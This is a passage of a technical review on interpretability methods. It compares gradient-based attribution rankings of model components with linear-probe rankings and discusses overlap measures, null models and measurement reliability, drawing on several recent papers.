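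Gradients can also overestimate true effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores connections between components and finds a weak fit between attribution patching and activation patching, with an R² of 0.27. The slope of the best-fit line implies that the gradient estimates were about twice the true effects.

### Gradient norms in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient rankings with ablation in transformers small enough to test every component. Each model had four layers of four attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven numbers. For each model, Ye chose a length at which it got between 20% and 75% of the lists entirely right.

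Ye's gradient score for a component is the root mean square of the loss's derivatives with respect to the component's weights, averaged over 50 batches of longer lists. For the ablation score, Ye replaced the component's output with its average value and recorded the fall in accuracy. The main comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

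| Task | Models | Mean correlation | Range | Mean correlation, output set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 | 0.34 |

The models for each task differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. One model's correlation of −0.18 is consistent with no relationship, although Ye describes its gradient ranking as inversely predictive. With only 20 components, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The evidence for a difference between the two tasks is much stronger.

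The gradient ranking fails on sorting partly because it compares components in different layers. The average gradient norm of the attention heads was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the fourth. Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient rank is at least six places above its ablation rank, and a "Hidden Hero" if it is at least six places below. Across the ten sorting models, 21 of the 35 Gradient Bloat heads were in the second layer and 17 of the 31 Hidden Hero heads were in the fourth. Ranking heads within each layer would remove this difference in scale between layers.

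Ye attributes the overrating to redundancy. On sorting, removing one overrated component lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. The group was therefore important even though its components had little effect individually. The small individual losses partly follow from the definition, since a component counts as overrated only if the effect of ablating it alone ranks low.

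But if the group matters this much, the gradient's high ranking of its members was arguably correct, and the one-at-a-time ablations were misleading. Another of Ye's results supports this reading for sorting, where removing the top two overrated components lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the top two underrated ones. On reversal, removing the overrated pair lowered performance by 10.1 points, compared with 36.4 for the underrated pair.

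Ye reports that joint removal did 14 times the damage that individual removals predict. That figure divides the loss from removing a group, 43.8 points, by the loss from removing one component, 3.1 points, but the natural prediction for a group is the sum of its members' losses. Ye does not state how many components each joint removal included. If each included 3.5, the average number of overrated heads per model (35 across ten models), the predicted loss would be about 11 points and the actual loss about four times that. The figures for the top two components give a similar ratio, 25.4 to 6.2. Both calculations are rough. In two of the ten models accuracy fell to zero, so the measured loss could not have been larger.

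A joint loss can also exceed the sum of the individual losses without redundancy. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was right. Suppose the right number scores 5 points above the next-highest number, and each removal cuts that lead by 2. Removing any one or two components changes no answers, but removing three makes the list wrong, even though no component has compensated for another.

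Ye's result also concerns one particular gradient score, the gradient norm. The norm leaves out the size of the weights, so it is not a first-order estimate of the effect of removing them. It also comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradients are largest where the model gives the right answer a low probability, so a high norm may identify the weights that further training would change most. The experiment is good evidence against using gradient norms to decide which parts of a model to remove, but it did not test activation times gradient or integrated gradients.

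### Testing gradient scores on sets of components

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested those scores and several others on 12 model-task combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used each score to rank a model's attention heads and MLP blocks. They then kept the normal activations of only the top-ranked components, replaced the others with activations from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the margin remained.

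Faithfulness is the share of the margin that remains, averaged over sets ranging from 0.1% of the components to all of them. It can exceed 1, because removing components that oppose the right answer increases the margin. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Since large sets dominate this average, Arora and colleagues also report compactness, which gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer.

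| Ranking method | Faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation change times gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 points | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Exact effect of replacing one component | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Exact effect of restoring one component | 0.28 | 0.06 |
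| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The figures are averages on the benchmark's validation set. The two faithfulness averages for exact effects are calculated from the 12 individual results. GIM modifies the gradient calculation to reduce saturation in attention. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by repeatedly choosing a random set size, partly replacing the components outside the current top group, and adjusting the scores to preserve the right answer.

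Attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, did no better than a random ranking on IOI in three of the four models. If a probe picked out the same components as a gradient ranking that poor, the agreement would be little evidence that the output depends on them. Integrated gradients with ten points did far better than attribution patching and nearly matched Matryoshka Attribution on compactness.

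Integrated gradients ranked components better for choosing sets than exact interventions on single components did, even though the exact interventions have no approximation error. Replacing one component in a normal run understates its importance if other components can substitute for it, and restoring one component in a run on the contrasting prompt understates its importance if it works only together with others. Arora and colleagues compute integrated gradients by moving the whole input from one prompt to the other, so all the components change at once. This may explain the better ranking.

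The choice of test can reverse the order of the methods. On GPT-2 IOI, Arora and colleagues measured a higher faithfulness for GIM (1.42) than for attribution patching (0.25), but Zhang and Wang measured a larger error for GIM (54.7% against 18.1%). Zhang and Wang tested the estimated effects of individual attention heads, while Arora and colleagues tested whether a set of attention heads and MLP blocks preserved the behaviour. This difference may account for much of the reversal, because Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with their own ranking mainly about MLP blocks.

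The gap between gradient methods was smaller for individual MLP neurons. Across eight grammar and arithmetic tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, average faithfulness was 1.49 for activation change times gradient, 1.47 for integrated gradients, and 6.22 for Matryoshka Attribution, which trains its ranking directly on interventions. On compactness, integrated gradients scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 for activation change times gradient and 0.56 for the standard version of Matryoshka Attribution. Integrated gradients were therefore competitive with Matryoshka Attribution for short lists of neurons.

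Arora and colleagues also ranked the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. They reversed only the top-ranked changes and checked whether this removed a target behaviour without harming others. A gradient ranking closely related to integrated gradients found changes that affected the target behaviour, but reversing them damaged the model's other abilities more than reversing the changes chosen by Matryoshka Attribution.

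## Why would the two lists overlap?

A neuron can appear on both a probe's list and a gradient's list for reasons unrelated to the property the probe detects. Most of the scores depend on the neuron's output vector, and several also grow with the neuron's size. So the formulas alone produce some overlap, whether or not the model uses the property.

### How the formulas are related

In an MLP layer at one token position, neuron j has activation aⱼ and output vector vⱼ, and the layer adds the sum of all the aⱼvⱼ to the residual stream h. Let g be the derivative of the margin M with respect to h just after this addition, including any effects through later layers. A small change in h changes M by the dot product of that change with g. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses this rule to separate the size of a change from its direction, which alone determines whether the margin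 rises or falls.

Raising aⱼ by a small amount ε moves h by εvⱼ, so M changes by ε(g · vⱼ). The gradient with respect to the activation is therefore

∂M/∂aⱼ = g · vⱼ.

This has the same form as the probe's score, w · vⱼ, with g in place of w.

The gradient with respect to the output vector is different. Changing vⱼ by a small vector moves h by aⱼ times that vector, so

∂M/∂vⱼ = aⱼg.

The output vector no longer appears in this gradient. At a single position, g is the same for every neuron in the layer, so ranking neurons by the gradient's norm is the same as ranking them by the absolute value of their activations.

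Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the results brings the output vector back:

vⱼ · (aⱼg) = aⱼ(g · vⱼ).

| Score | Formula | What it depends on in neuron j |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, cosine similarity | w · vⱼ divided by both lengths | Direction of vⱼ |
| Probe, dot product | w · vⱼ | Direction and length of vⱼ |
| Activation gradient | g · vⱼ | Direction and length of vⱼ |
| Norm of the output-vector gradient | length of aⱼg | Activation |
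| Gradient times weight | aⱼ(g · vⱼ) | Activation, and direction and length of vⱼ |

With several positions, the gradient's norm no longer depends on activation size alone. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient for a neuron's output vector is a sum over positions of the neuron's activation times g, the gradient at that position. These terms can cancel. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at two positions where g is (1, 0) and (−1, 0), its total gradient is zero. A neuron with an activation of 1 at only one of those positions has a gradient of norm 1 and ranks higher.

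For input weights, the gradient norm does depend on the output vector vⱼ. In a neuron without a gate, the activation is f(kⱼ · h), where kⱼ is the vector of input weights and h is the layer's input, and the gradient with respect to kⱼ is (g · vⱼ) × f′(kⱼ · h) × h. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) draws the same distinction for gated neurons. The output weights' gradient depends only on g and the activation, while the gradients of both sets of input weights also require backpropagating through the output weights. Ranking input weights by gradient norm therefore has a built-in connection to the probe's ranking that is missing when output weights are ranked the same way.

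### An example with four neurons

In this invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, the probe direction is w = (1, 0) and the output gradient is g = (0.6, 0.8). The four output vectors and w all have length 1, so each output vector's dot product with w equals its cosine similarity with w. The top two are those with the largest absolute scores.

| Neuron | Output vector | Activation | Probe | Activation gradient | Norm of output-vector gradient | Gradient times weight |
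|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | 3 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 3 | −0.84 |
| Top two | | | 1 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 3 |

For the same model, prompt and probe, the probe's list shares one neuron with the activation gradient's list, one with the gradient norm's, and two with the list from gradient times weight. Two random pairs from four neurons would share one neuron on average and match completely one time in six, so none of these overlaps would be convincing evidence.

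Neuron 1 appears on both the probe's list and the gradient-norm list, but its gradient norm is high only because its activation is 2. The norm would be the same if the neuron wrote in any other direction.

Neuron 4 increases the probe's score and lowers the margin. It would appear in both lists if they were longer and ranked by absolute value, even though its effect on the answer is the opposite of what one would expect from the probe. Checking whether the signs agree is an easy way to catch such cases.

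Two methods can also give the same neuron a high score but differ on which of its weights matter. Neuron 3 is in the top two for both the probe and gradient times weight. The probe's score of 0.80 comes entirely from the first entry of the neuron's output vector, since w is zero in the second dimension. The gradient times weight score comes equally from both entries, at 0.48 each.

### When w and g point in similar directions

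The overlap is informative if it arises because w and g are similar. When the probe direction w is close to g, a small change in h along w changes the margin, so the output is sensitive to the direction in which the probe found the property.

Suppose the output vectors have equal length and are isotropic, meaning that they point equally often in every direction. Averaging the product (w · v)(g · v) over such vectors gives a fixed multiple of w · g. The averages of (w · v)² and (g · v)² give the same multiple of the squared lengths of w and g. The correlation between the signed scores is therefore

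(w · g) / (length of w × length of g),

which is the cosine between w and g.

Lists of top neurons can overlap little even when this cosine is fairly high. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, the two scores approximately follow a joint normal distribution. Under that assumption, one can calculate how many of the neurons in the probe's top 1% by absolute score should also be in the top 1% by activation gradient:

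| Cosine between w and g | Expected share of the probe's top 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 51% |

The probe direction w and the gradient g can be related even when their lists overlap little. If their cosine is 0.5, nine in ten of the probe's top neurons would be missing from the gradient's list.

The gradient g also changes from prompt to prompt, while w stays fixed. If researchers average signed activation gradients over prompts, the relevant cosine is between w and the average g. If they average absolute values, as Tiwari and colleagues did for SAE features, no single direction reproduces the gradient ranking.

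How researchers fit the probe affects how close w is likely to be to g. If g pointed along the DAS direction in the Llama-2-7B experiment by Emneby and colleagues, the expected overlap in the top 1% would be about 1.2% for the unregularised probe (cosine 0.09) and about half for the best ridge probe (cosine 0.90). But the two directions could differ, because DAS optimises the results of swapping activations between prompts, whereas g measures the response to a tiny change on a single prompt.

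The data from that experiment also suggest why an unregularised probe can be so far from g. Only 120 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year more than three standard errors from zero, and chance would produce about 11. The probe still fitted a coefficient for every direction.

Regularised probes put less of their weight on low-variance directions, which helps the lists overlap only if the output is sensitive to the directions that vary more. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds that this depends on the model. In GPT-2, one or two directions account for most of the variance in the final layer, but keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. In the Pythia and Qwen models tested, the highest-variance directions roughly coincided with those that mattered most for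 the output.

Steering experiments give less direct evidence about w and g. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares directions ranging from a classifier's coefficients to the difference between the class averages. The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and measured each direction's steering effect at a fixed level of disruption to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference between the averages as those that classified best.

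The gap is even larger in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies directions for human values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe directions detected whether a text emphasised a value. The steering directions were the average shifts in activation when the model wrote text emphasising that value, and adding them changed which values the model emphasised. Across layers 8 to 28, the mean absolute cosine between the two kinds of direction ranged from 0.025 to 0.037, while random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.012.

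Two perpendicular directions can both raise the margin, so neither result shows that w is perpendicular to g. In the four-neuron example, g is (0.6, 0.8), so moving h along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) increases M. A direction that steers well must have a substantial dot product with g, at least for small steps, but it need not point along g. Researchers can calculate the cosine between w and g directly, since one backward pass gives g for a prompt.

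### When large neurons rank highly on both lists

Two rankings can also overlap because both scores scale with the length of a neuron's output vector v. If one neuron's output vector points in the same direction as another's but is ten times as long, both w · v and g · v are ten times as large, whether or not w and g are related.

The strength of this effect depends on how much sizes vary. Write the two absolute scores as r|x| and r|y|, where r is the neuron's size and x and y depend on its direction. Suppose that w and g are unrelated, so that x and y are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that r is independent of them and that log r has variance s². Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

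log(r|x|) = log r + log|x| and log(r|y|) = log r + log|y|.

The only shared term is log r, so the covariance is s². The logarithm of the absolute value of a standard normal variable has variance π²/8, or about 1.23, so each log score has variance s² + π²/8. The correlation is therefore

s² / (s² + π²/8).

For s = 1 the correlation is 0.45, even though the probe direction is unrelated to the output. It falls to 0.17 for s = 0.5 and rises to 0.76 for s = 2. If log sizes are also normally distributed, s = 1 means that about two thirds of neurons have sizes between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median.

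The choice of scores determines which measure of size they have in common. A probe's dot product and the activation gradient both scale with the length of the output vector. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on that length, so replacing the dot product with it makes the correlation zero under the same assumptions. Comparing the dot product with gradient times weight instead lowers the correlation, because the activation adds variation to only one of the scores. If the logarithms of length and activation are independent and each have variance 1, the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.37.

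If researchers multiply the probe's score by the activation to measure each neuron's actual contribution, both rankings depend on activation size. In the four-neuron example, the probe's scores become 2, 0, 0.8 and 1.8, so the top two are neurons 1 and 4. The gradient-norm ranking has the same top two, even though it contains no information about what any of the neurons write.

Activation size does not seem to explain why Tiwari and colleagues' two rankings of SAE features overlap. Their probe score, |w · d|, and their gradient score both leave out the feature's activation. They also checked whether the gradient ranking followed average activation size anyway, and found a correlation of only 0.07.

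Output vectors can also vary much more in some directions than in others, which breaks the isotropic assumption. Suppose that their variance is 100 times as large along one direction, u, as along any other. Let w and g be perpendicular to each other, but let each have a cosine of 0.2 with u. For output vectors that average to zero, the correlation between the signed scores is then

(100 × 0.04 − 0.04) / (100 × 0.04 + 0.96) = 0.80.

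A tiny step along w would leave the margin unchanged, because w · g is zero. But neurons that write strongly along u would score high on both lists. Making all the output vectors the same length would not necessarily remove this overlap, since the vectors could still cluster around u.

A gradient ranking that favours large neurons may be correct, since removing a large contribution often has a large effect. But the overlap is not evidence that the neurons matter because of the property the probe detects. The same neurons might also rank highly for probes of unrelated properties, so any estimate of chance overlap should account for neuron size.

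### Agreement near the output

Close to the output, a probe and a gradient can agree almost automatically if researchers train the probe to predict the model's own answer. Leaving out the normalisation that models usually apply to h after the last layer, the score for token A is u_A · h, where u_A is the row of the final matrix for that token. The margin between answers A and B is therefore

M = (u_A − u_B) · h,

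and its gradient is g = u_A − u_B on every prompt.

Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression to predict M from the final value of h. Setting w = g predicts M perfectly, and if the activations vary in every direction, no other w does. The probe's score w · v then equals the activation gradient g · v for every neuron in the last MLP layer. The two lists are identical regardless of what the prompts are about or how the model arrived at its answers, because the probe has reproduced the model's final step.

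Researchers more often label each prompt by which answer the model preferred. The boundary between the two labels is the set of points where M = 0, and it is perpendicular to g, so the weight vector of a classifier that classified every possible activation correctly would also point along g. The agreement is less exact in practice, for instance because many other directions can also separate the training data when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

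The automatic agreement is weaker if we instead use the difference between the class averages. If h is normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, this difference points along Σg rather than g, so it tilts towards high-variance directions.

Many recent models apply a final normalisation that divides h by its root-mean-square size and rescales each coordinate by a fixed factor. This makes the margin a non-linear function of h, which complicates its gradient. But the boundary between answers often stays flat, because dividing by a positive number does not change which answer has the higher score. A linear probe can therefore still separate the model's answers perfectly.

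The same thing happens with the gradient of the loss. Katz and colleagues show that, without the final normalisation, this gradient is a weighted sum of the output rows for all tokens. The target token's row has weight p − 1, where p is the target's probability, and every other row has a weight equal to its token's probability. When answers A and B have nearly all the probability and A is the target, the gradient is close to −(1 − p)(u_A − u_B). It therefore points in the opposite direction to the margin's gradient, and a ranking by absolute value within a single prompt would be almost the same.

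Katz and colleagues note that the residual stream also carries this vector back past later layers, so it forms part of the gradient at every MLP. The later layers add their own terms. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation* proposes measuring their influence on a layer's output weights by taking the cosine between the full gradient and an approximation that uses only the direct route to the output. A value near 1 would suggest that much of the automatic agreement extends back to that layer.

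In the last MLP layer, the gradient correctly measures the neurons' direct effects. When the margin M is linear, removing a neuron's contribution aⱼvⱼ lowers M by exactly aⱼ(g · vⱼ). The probe has only recovered g from the model's answers, so its agreement with the gradient is not a second piece of evidence that the neurons affect the answer. The agreement also does not show which property of the prompt led to the answer.

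Training the probe on correct answers instead of the model's own answers does not always avoid this. If the model is right 95% of the time, the two sets of labels differ on only 5% of the prompts, and a probe near the output can do well on either set by pointing close to g. The labels need to differ often enough to distinguish the property from the answer. They did in the main experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, who trained their probe on the truth of each statement while instructing the model to answer deceptively. The model's answers matched the truth on only 40% of the statements.

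Counting tasks also separate the correct answer from the model's answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B how many times an animal appeared in a passage. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the count with an R² above 0.99, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time when restricted to the digits 1 to 9. Across layers, the average absolute cosine between the probe directions and the output rows for number tokens was 0.016, about the same as for random directions (0.013). In a control experiment, a probe for the model's own next token had a cosine of 0.115, compared with 0.035 for the count probe.

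Garcia also trained only the nine output rows for the digits, leaving the residual stream unchanged. Accuracy on the restricted test rose to 60.7%, so the model had enough information about the count to do better but was not converting it into the right digit. The same edit gave 0% accuracy when the model generated text freely.

The control result fits the idea that a probe for the model's own answer aligns better with the output, but 0.115 is far below the near-perfect alignment in the two-answer case. One reason may be that Garcia compared the count probes with single output rows, whereas the gradient of a margin is the difference between two rows. The digit rows are similar (average cosine 0.735), and a direction that raises every digit's score equally does not help the model choose between digits.

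SAE features can also score highly because they have a direct route to the output. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) finds that features whose directions align with the output matrix tend to have larger measured effects on the next token. It argues that many of these features are meaningful, so correcting for alignment can remove a real signal along with the direct effect. The correlation between alignment and effect was stronger in shallow layers (0.35) than in deep ones (0.09). If the direct route fully explained the correlation, one would expect it to be stronger near the output.

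## How should the overlap be measured?

A probe's list and a gradient's list will usually share some neurons, if only because both can favour large ones. Whether a particular overlap is surprising depends on how researchers count it and on how much overlap they would expect if the two methods had no relevant finding in common. The field has no standard for either choice.

### Measures of agreement

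Suppose two methods rank the same N components, researchers keep the top k from each ranking, and x components appear on both lists.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction | x / k | How much of one list is also on the other? |
| Jaccard index | x / (2k − x) | How much of the combined list is on both? |
| Enrichment | x / (k²/N) | How many times larger is the overlap than for two random lists? |
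| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | Do the rankings agree across all N components? |
| Kendall correlation | Share of pairs in the same order minus share in the opposite order | How often do the rankings agree about which of two components is higher? |
| Rank-biased overlap (RBO) | (1 − p) × sum over d of p^(d−1) × shared fraction of the top d | Do the rankings agree near the top? |

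*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) points out that for lists of a fixed length, the Jaccard index depends only on the number of components they share. It is still easy to confuse with the shared fraction. Two lists of ten with eight components in common have a shared fraction of 0.8 (8/10) but a Jaccard index of 0.67 (8/12).

The k²/N in the enrichment formula is the expected overlap between two random lists, since each of the k components on the first list has a k/N chance of being on the second. RBO averages the shared fraction over every list length, with a parameter p between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight the top ranks get. At p = 0.9, the first ten ranks get about 86% of the weight.

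These measures can disagree about the same rankings. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with their instruction-tuned versions. It used a gradient-based method to rank the connections that affect whether a model follows a false statement in its prompt or the fact it learned in training. It applied one method to each pair of models, rather than two methods to one model, but the same measures apply here.

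| Model family | Jaccard, top 10 | Jaccard, top 50 | Jaccard, top 1,000 | RBO (p = 0.9) | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Gemma | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Qwen had the highest Kendall correlation and the lowest RBO. The full rankings cover between 87,000 and 390,000 connections, so the Kendall correlation mostly reflects the order of connections far below the top. RBO and the shared fraction are better measures of whether two methods pick out the same important weights, because they focus on the top of the rankings.

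The list length matters as much as the measure. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to call an overlap high above 0.6 and low below 0.3. For all three families, the overlap is high at the top 10 and falls between the thresholds at the top 1,000. The paper calls the values at 1,000 low, although they are above 0.3. Researchers who choose the length after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the overlap counts as high.

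Researchers also have to decide whether to average before or after comparing rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares ways of tracing a model's outputs to its training documents, calculates Spearman, Kendall and RBO for each test example and then averages them. Averaging the scores first could give a different answer, because two methods' average scores can produce similar rankings even when the methods disagree on most test examples.

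### The overlap between a truth probe and a gradient

Tiwari and colleagues compared a probe ranking and a gradient ranking of 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They report the number of shared features and the number expected by chance. The enrichment is the first number divided by the second.

| Features on each list | Shared | Shared fraction | Expected by chance | Enrichment |
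|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.016 | 128 |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 0.15 | 46 |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.61 | 20 |
| 200 | 22 | 11% | 2.44 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 126 | 12.3% | 64 | 2 |

The last row comes from the sets they built for their ablation experiments. The shared fraction stays near 12% throughout, while the enrichment falls from 128 to 2, because enrichment is the shared fraction multiplied by N/k and so falls in inverse proportion to the list length k. "Twelve per cent of the features are shared" and "the overlap is 128 times chance" can both describe these rankings accurately, but they give readers very different impressions.

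The figure of 128 also depends on only two shared features. With one it would be 64, and with three it would be 192. If both lists were random, two or more shared features in the top 16 would happen about once in 9,000 tries. The probability of 22 or more in the top 200 would be below one in ten trillion. The longer list therefore gives far stronger evidence that the overlap is not due to chance, even though its enrichment is much lower. Reporting x, k and N together lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

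The Spearman correlation between the full rankings is 0.10, which understates the agreement near the top. If the rankings came from jointly normal scores with that correlation, their top 200s would be expected to share about 5 features. They share 22, so the agreement is concentrated among the highest-ranked features. This may be because a small group of features both encodes truth and affects the answer, or because a few features rank highly for almost any direction, for instance because many feature directions cluster together. The overlap counts can't distinguish these explanations.

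### Sign, layer and unit of analysis

Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by absolute value in both methods, so a shared feature could raise the probe's truth score but lower the model's preference for "True". To check for this, researchers would need to take the signed average of the gradient and count how many shared features have the sign the probe predicts. If the signs were unrelated, about half would match.

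Leaving out the sign can make rankings look more similar. For attention heads, Pandere and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between the absolute scores of the original and tuned models, but 0.65 to 0.84 between the signed scores. The top connections rarely differed in sign. Of the 199 on either top-50 list across the three families, 186 had the same sign in both versions.

Pooling neurons across layers can also create agreement. If a gradient method gives higher scores to neurons in late layers, and the probe direction also aligns best with those layers, the lists will overlap even if the two methods rank the neurons within every layer differently. Reporting the overlap within each layer removes this effect.

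The unit of analysis determines the number of candidates, which affects what a given overlap means. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two attribution methods on six tasks in five models. One was a form of integrated gradients, and the other replaced the gradient with a modified backward calculation. They ranked either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), with 234 to 1,188 per model, or individual MLP neurons, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model. A unit went on a task's list if it was in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

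The two methods' lists for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The neuron overlap is lower, but it is at least 30 times chance, while the component overlap is only about two to six times chance. Neurons varied so much from prompt to prompt that few qualified, and the reported rates of reuse imply that a typical task list contained less than 1% of the neurons. Two random lists of that size would have a Jaccard index below 0.005. The component lists contained roughly 8% to 18% of the components, and random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.04 to 0.09.

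### What overlap would chance produce?

The calculations so far assume that every component is equally likely to be on either list. This uniform null model is easy to use, because the overlap then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which gives exact probabilities, but it is also very easy to reject. In Pandere and colleagues' comparisons of attention heads, the weakest overlap was 7 of the top 10, and the probability of at least that much overlap between random lists was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A result like this shows only that the two lists are related. Any property that raises a component's rank under both methods, including a neuron's size or its layer, will produce an overlap above the uniform expectation.

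Li and Subramani's results for the Gemma 2 models show how large the difference can be. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, but MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the lists from integrated gradients. Suppose two such lists each contained 22 MLP blocks. Under the uniform null, the expected overlap is 22²/234, or about 2. But two lists of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18, and would share 18.6 on average if chosen at random. An overlap of 19 would therefore be about nine times the uniform expectation, but almost exactly what we would expect if each method had picked its 22 MLP blocks at random.

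A matched null corrects for this. Researchers sort components into groups that are alike in whatever might favour them, such as type, layer and size. If group s has n_s components, of which a_s are on one list and b_s are on the other, the expected overlap is

sum over groups of a_s × b_s / n_s.

Each group could contain neurons from the same layer with similar output-vector lengths, and with similar average activations if the scores depend on activation.

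Researchers can't easily guess how much overlap will remain after matching. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that two language models pick out of a document. The raw overlap was 62.3%, but the sentences' positions explained 42 percentage points of that, leaving about 20. The null replaced each selected sentence with one of similar position and length. Two earlier versions were wrong because they let the same replacement appear twice, which shrank the random sets and exaggerated how far the real overlap exceeded chance. One of them was off by almost a full sentence. Researchers who match neurons by layer and size also need to keep the list lengths fixed.

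Matching requires researchers to think of every relevant property in advance. They can instead replace the probe direction w with a random direction r, leaving the model's output vectors and the gradient ranking unchanged. They then rank the neurons by |r · v| and count how many of the top k are also on the gradient's list. Repeating this many times shows how often a random direction overlaps with the gradient's list as much as the probe does. Long output vectors score highly for most random directions too, so this null accounts for length automatically.

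The random directions should vary in the same way as the activations, rather than being isotropic. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models respond to perturbations, builds 40 random directions from differences between activations, so that they inherit the activations' covariance. However, if one principal direction has more variance than all the others combined, most of these differences will point roughly along it, and the 40 directions will provide far fewer than 40 independent comparisons.

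Refitting the probe on shuffled labels also tests the fitting procedure. When labels are random, the class averages are the averages of two random groups, so the difference between them has the same pattern of covariance as the differences between activations. An unregularised regression probe fitted to shuffled labels would point mostly along directions with almost no variance, because sampling noise inflates its coefficients there. The shuffled probes therefore need the same fitting method and penalty as the real one, so that differences in procedure don't affect the comparison.

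Beating shuffled labels shows that some real property of the text is involved, but not necessarily the intended one. A truth probe might also detect topic or confidence. The most demanding comparison uses probes for other real properties, and it can change the conclusion. In Li and Subramani's experiments, integrated gradients gave component lists for different tasks with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, far above the 0.23 for two methods on the same task. A value of 0.56 for a single pair of tasks is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism, since even the lists for addition and multiple-choice science questions overlapped substantially. Neuron lists for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark.

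For each label, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) finds the top neurons for audio and the top neurons for text, and tests their overlap in two ways. It first compares each overlap with the hypergeometric null. It then subtracts the average overlap for mismatched labels from the average for matching labels, and checks how often randomly pairing the audio labels with the text labels gives a difference at least as large.

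The same design would suit probes and gradients. Researchers could train probes for several properties, calculate gradients for the behaviours that should depend on each, and test whether a truth probe overlaps more with the gradient of "True" versus "False" than with the gradients of other behaviours. With three properties, the probes can be matched to the gradients in only six ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Four properties lower this to 1/24, or about 0.04, and five to 1/120.

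Tiwari and colleagues compared their overlap only with the uniform null. All their features come from one layer, so layer differences can't explain the result. We don't know whether other probes or random directions would produce a similar overlap.

### Repeatability

A low overlap may mean only that one of the rankings is noisy. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part and independent noise. The reliability of a ranking is the stable part's share of the variance, which is also the expected correlation between the scores from two repeats on fresh data. The correlation between two methods is then

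correlation of the stable parts × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If two methods have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 and their stable parts agree perfectly, their expected correlation is 0.63, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

Noise would have to be extreme to explain a correlation as low as 0.10. If the two rankings had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to 0.16. For noise alone to reduce perfect agreement to 0.10, the product of the reliabilities would have to be 0.01, which would require, for example, that both be 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how repeatable their rankings are, but it seems unlikely that both are that unreliable.

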